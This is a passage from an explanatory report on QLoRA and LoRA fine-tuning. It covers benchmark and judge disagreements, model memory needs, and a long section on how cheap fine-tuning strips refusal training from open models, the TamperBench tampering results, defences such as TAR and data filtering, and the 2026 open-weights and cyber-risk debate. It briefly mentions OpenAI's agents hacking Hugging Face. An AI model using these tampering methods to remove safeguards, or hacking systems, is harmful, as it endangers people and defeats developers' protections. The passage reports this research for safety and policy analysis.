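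Head-to-head comparisons also gave mixed results. Dettmers and colleagues converted the outcomes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Human raters on the same 80 prompts put the largest Guanaco well ahead of ChatGPT, at 1023 to 916. On a larger set of 953 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, ChatGPT was slightly ahead, at 1015 to 1008, even though those prompts came from the same collection as Guanaco's training data.

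The judges often disagreed. Human raters ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on individual answers was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority, and only 0.42 among the human raters. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about many of the answers. They write in the abstract that current chatbot benchmarks are "not trustworthy" for measuring how good a chatbot is, and that caution applies to their own 99.3% result.

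On MMLU, however, the largest Guanaco scored 62.2, below the 63.4 of the untuned LLaMA it came from. Fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on FLAN v2, a large collection of academic-style tasks, gave the best MMLU score, 63.9, but the resulting chatbot reached only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that how well the training data suits the task matters more than the amount of data, and that a high score on one kind of test is a poor predictor of performance on the other.

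Guanaco seems to have learned how to hold a conversation without learning much else. Asked to factorise 1833, it called the number prime and then offered a factorisation anyway, also wrong. (The answer is 3 × 13 × 47. The paper's own correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is wrong too.)

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

QLoRA is about as accurate as 16-bit LoRA, so its accuracy depends on how good LoRA is. Thinking Machines tested LoRA on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with ranks from 1 to 512. For each set-up they tried a range of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

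With small and medium-sized instruction datasets, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and performed as well in the end. When the dataset was too big for the adapter, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at first but then learned more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. The tests confirmed that adapters are useful beyond the attention layers, since attention-only LoRA did worse even with about the same number of trainable parameters.

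In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers were right, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected this because a reward at the end of an attempt provides only about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning provides roughly one bit per token, so it can reach an adapter's capacity much sooner.

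Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in LoRA because it builds Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models with it. Tinker's documentation gives a rule of thumb, repeated in the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. Guanaco easily meets this rule. Its 9,209 examples, at no more than 512 tokens each, total under 5 million tokens, and even a 26 MB adapter has about 13 million parameters.

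Other researchers' results broadly agree. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a study in which a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA learned from human preferences as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, or slightly better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a less favourable result for LoRA on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Over 15 runs of each method, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. But the researchers had fixed the learning rates in advance, and both were four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score on validation data by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, which could account for the whole gap. The best learning rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, the same ratio that Thinking Machines found.

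Badly chosen settings can also make full fine-tuning look worse than it is. In *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge*, Huang (2025) trained Llama 3 on security questions and got 84.3% with QLoRA, 84.0% with LoRA and 76.2% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning used a different batch size and learning rate, so its low score is weak evidence that the method is worse. The QLoRA and LoRA runs used the same settings, and their near-identical scores are modest further evidence that 4-bit storage does not hurt performance.

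LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model in different ways even when the resulting scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, analysed the weights after training and found that the two methods produce very different mathematical structure. A test on the training task could miss a difference that shows up on other tasks.

The case for QLoRA is strong for someone with one GPU and a few thousand examples, provided they try several learning rates. The case is weaker for teaching a model a large amount of new material.

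### What fits on one GPU now

In 2023, a method that could handle 65 billion parameters was enough for the largest LLaMA model. The leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now far bigger. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At 4.127 bits each, its parameters take up 516 GB.

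Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. 问舟 also reports that it ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4.127 bits | 48 GB cards for the weights alone |
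|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 65 billion | 33.5 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 516 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,444 GB | 31 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. Most of its weights are split into separate blocks, and the model selects a few for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for its predecessor, lists 896 blocks, with 16 selected at a time. Using only a few blocks reduces computation, but all of them must still be stored because the next token may need different ones. Even 104 billion parameters would take 54 GB.

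Better quantization is unlikely to close a gap this wide. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Kimi K3 as already using MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so converting it to NF4 would save little or no memory.

Smaller models can fit on a consumer card. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page. If it had the same overhead as the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco, it would take about 17 GB, leaving some room for training on a 24 GB card.

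## Wider access and the removal of safety training

### The authors' case for access

Both papers end with a short statement about their likely effects on society. In the LLM.int8() paper, Dettmers and colleagues expected their method to especially help researchers with the fewest resources, who could now run models that had been too large for their machines. But they warned that it might also widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, because a company with many GPUs could use it to serve more models on the same hardware. They expected wide access to large models to have both good and bad effects, which they called "difficult to predict".

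A year later, Dettmers and colleagues were more optimistic. In the QLoRA paper, they called the method "an equalizing factor" between large corporations and small teams, and expected its impact to be "broadly positive". They hoped people would fine-tune models on their own phones and so keep their data private. They estimated that an iPhone could process 3 million tokens of training text overnight while charging. At that rate, one pass through Guanaco's training data would take at most two nights.

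The QLoRA paper acknowledges that fine-tuning is "a dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm". But it argues that equal access allows better independent analysis than leaving language models with large corporations that release neither models nor code for outsiders to audit.

The benefit to research depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. QLoRA lets a doctoral student study the inner workings of LLaMA, but not of ChatGPT, whose weights aren't public.

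The team made both methods easy to adopt by building them into Hugging Face's software library. The 8-bit method worked from the start on nearly every language model that Hugging Face hosted. The team also released 32 sets of QLoRA adapters, one for each combination of four LLaMA sizes and eight training datasets. Adapters are small enough to share easily, and users can add one to a model like a plugin.

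### Training away refusals

Developers usually fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning can remove this behavior. In *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used quantized LoRA to remove nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models with one GPU and less than $200.

They concluded that developers should evaluate this risk before releasing a model, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. They thought the models of the time could do only limited harm, but expected later ones to be much more dangerous.

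### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. A chatbot fine-tuned on customer-service transcripts, for example, may answer requests it used to refuse.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied tamper resistance, or how well a model's safeguards survive later changes to its weights. They gave models harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate tampering.

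The 0.35 is probably higher than most people would get from fine-tuning once with ordinary settings. For each model and type of fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training set-ups and reported the most harmful result that left the model's abilities largely intact. But people who mean no harm have little reason to check whether fine-tuning has weakened their model's safety training.

Guanaco had no safety training to lose, because Dettmers and colleagues built it on base LLaMA models, which had only been through their initial training. Base models often give poor answers to harmful requests only because they are bad at following any instructions, so turning one into a good chatbot can make it more useful for harmful purposes even if it never refused anything. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 on the same scale, while the version tuned to follow instructions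 scored 0.64.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more cautious. One of the eight datasets in the QLoRA experiments was HH-RLHF, which Anthropic made to train assistants to be helpful and harmless.

### How much QLoRA adds to the risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology, and finds that this risk is low in some cases. One can apply the same test to QLoRA by asking what it lets people do that they could not do before.

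QLoRA did not make removing safety training much easier for an attacker who rents hardware. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least eleven data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each, ordinary LoRA needs two and QLoRA needs one. Most of the reduction came from LoRA, which was already two years old when QLoRA was published, and anyone who can rent one GPU for a short job can probably rent two.

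Some methods of removing safety training need no fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested one that changes a model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights. On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was less effective than fine-tuning, but it does not depend on QLoRA.

QLoRA makes more difference to people using their own computers than to customers of a cloud company, which can close their accounts. Nobody supervises a graphics card at home, but the models that fit on one are fairly small. The largest open-weight models, which are presumably more dangerous if misused, need dozens of cards even at 4 bits. QLoRA's contribution to the risk therefore looks small, though this judgement is based on hardware requirements, not on data about what people have done with it.

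### Defences against tampering

Developers of open models have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, most with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless fine-tuning, six used deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and one was the method that does not change the weights.

They counted only results in which a model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Without this rule, a badly damaged model could look dangerous because it agreed to help with anything, even if its help was of little use. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers maximised its harmfulness with no limit on the damage.

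Even with the rule, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences. Two of those did slightly better than the rest: CRL, which alters how the model represents harmful requests internally, and TAR, which simulates tampering during training.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Highest harmfulness after tampering |
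|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR brought an improvement, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half before anyone had tampered with the model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some worked better against a deliberately weakened attack, so defences like these may stop a half-hearted attempt. A defence called Booster, tuned for the weakened attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut the base Llama 3 8B's score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

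Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Developers' claims about their own defences also warrant caution. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

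### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Training a model to refuse requests does not remove the underlying knowledge. Developers can instead keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times better than earlier defences, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

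This is the most promising result so far. It makes sense that it would work better, because changing how a model behaves takes far less training than teaching it a subject it has never seen.

Filtering the training data has limits, though. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool might supply what the training left out. Developers also have to filter before they train, so the method can't help with models already released. The 10,000-step figure comes from the researchers who built the defence.

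Lermen and colleagues pointed out that filtering is even harder when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can find flaws in software is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them, and it learns much of that skill from ordinary code.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

By 2026 the argument was mostly about whether companies should release powerful models at all. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories that it suspected of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

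On 24 July, more than 250 companies and other organisations replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it. They argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are about as good. They also say closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, which is close to a point Dettmers and colleagues made in 2023.

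Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agrees with much of the letter and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not the weights are open.

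His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may well be riskier here, because it is very difficult to add guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he says that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against large-scale distillation.

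The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories draw their examples from cybersecurity, where many teams can search for flaws and fix them. Amodei's main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own example. The answer would then depend on what a particular model can do, which favours testing each model over a general rule for or against open weights.

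Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Hugging Face hosts the models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap open ones compete with it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from more scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warn of regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his aim.

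Commercial interest does not predict every position. OpenAI signed the letter two days after Axios had grouped it with Anthropic.

Some support for open weights comes from outside the industry. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that activists need these models to resist authoritarian governments. Amodei also fears such governments, but he focuses on what they can build, while the essay focuses on what citizens can use.

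### How far open models lag in cybersecurity

Closed models generally reach a new level of ability first, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how much time they have in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

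AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. The comparison does not show whether open models will catch up as quickly with the closed models of April 2026, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

AISI says that people with access to a model's weights can often reverse refusal training easily, but it barely needed to in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused a task, but this did not stop the testers.

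Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But a single test can overstate a model's ability, and Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a broader index from the research group Epoch AI. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

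### Harm so far

Anthropic argued in a September report that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes the report in its summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article on the dispute.

The clearest sceptic is Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter, Interconnects, signed the July letter. In early autumn he argued that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of the predicted damage. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

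A few months without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, but it does count against the strongest warnings, which implied that harm would be quick and obvious.

Open models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because its questions triggered the security filters on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, who thinks Hugging Face overstates this benefit. He says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

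Many experts favour a compromise called staged release, in which a developer keeps a model closed at first and widens access as evidence of its safety builds up. Z.ai chose to do something similar with GLM-5.3, giving it to selected security partners before releasing the weights. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.
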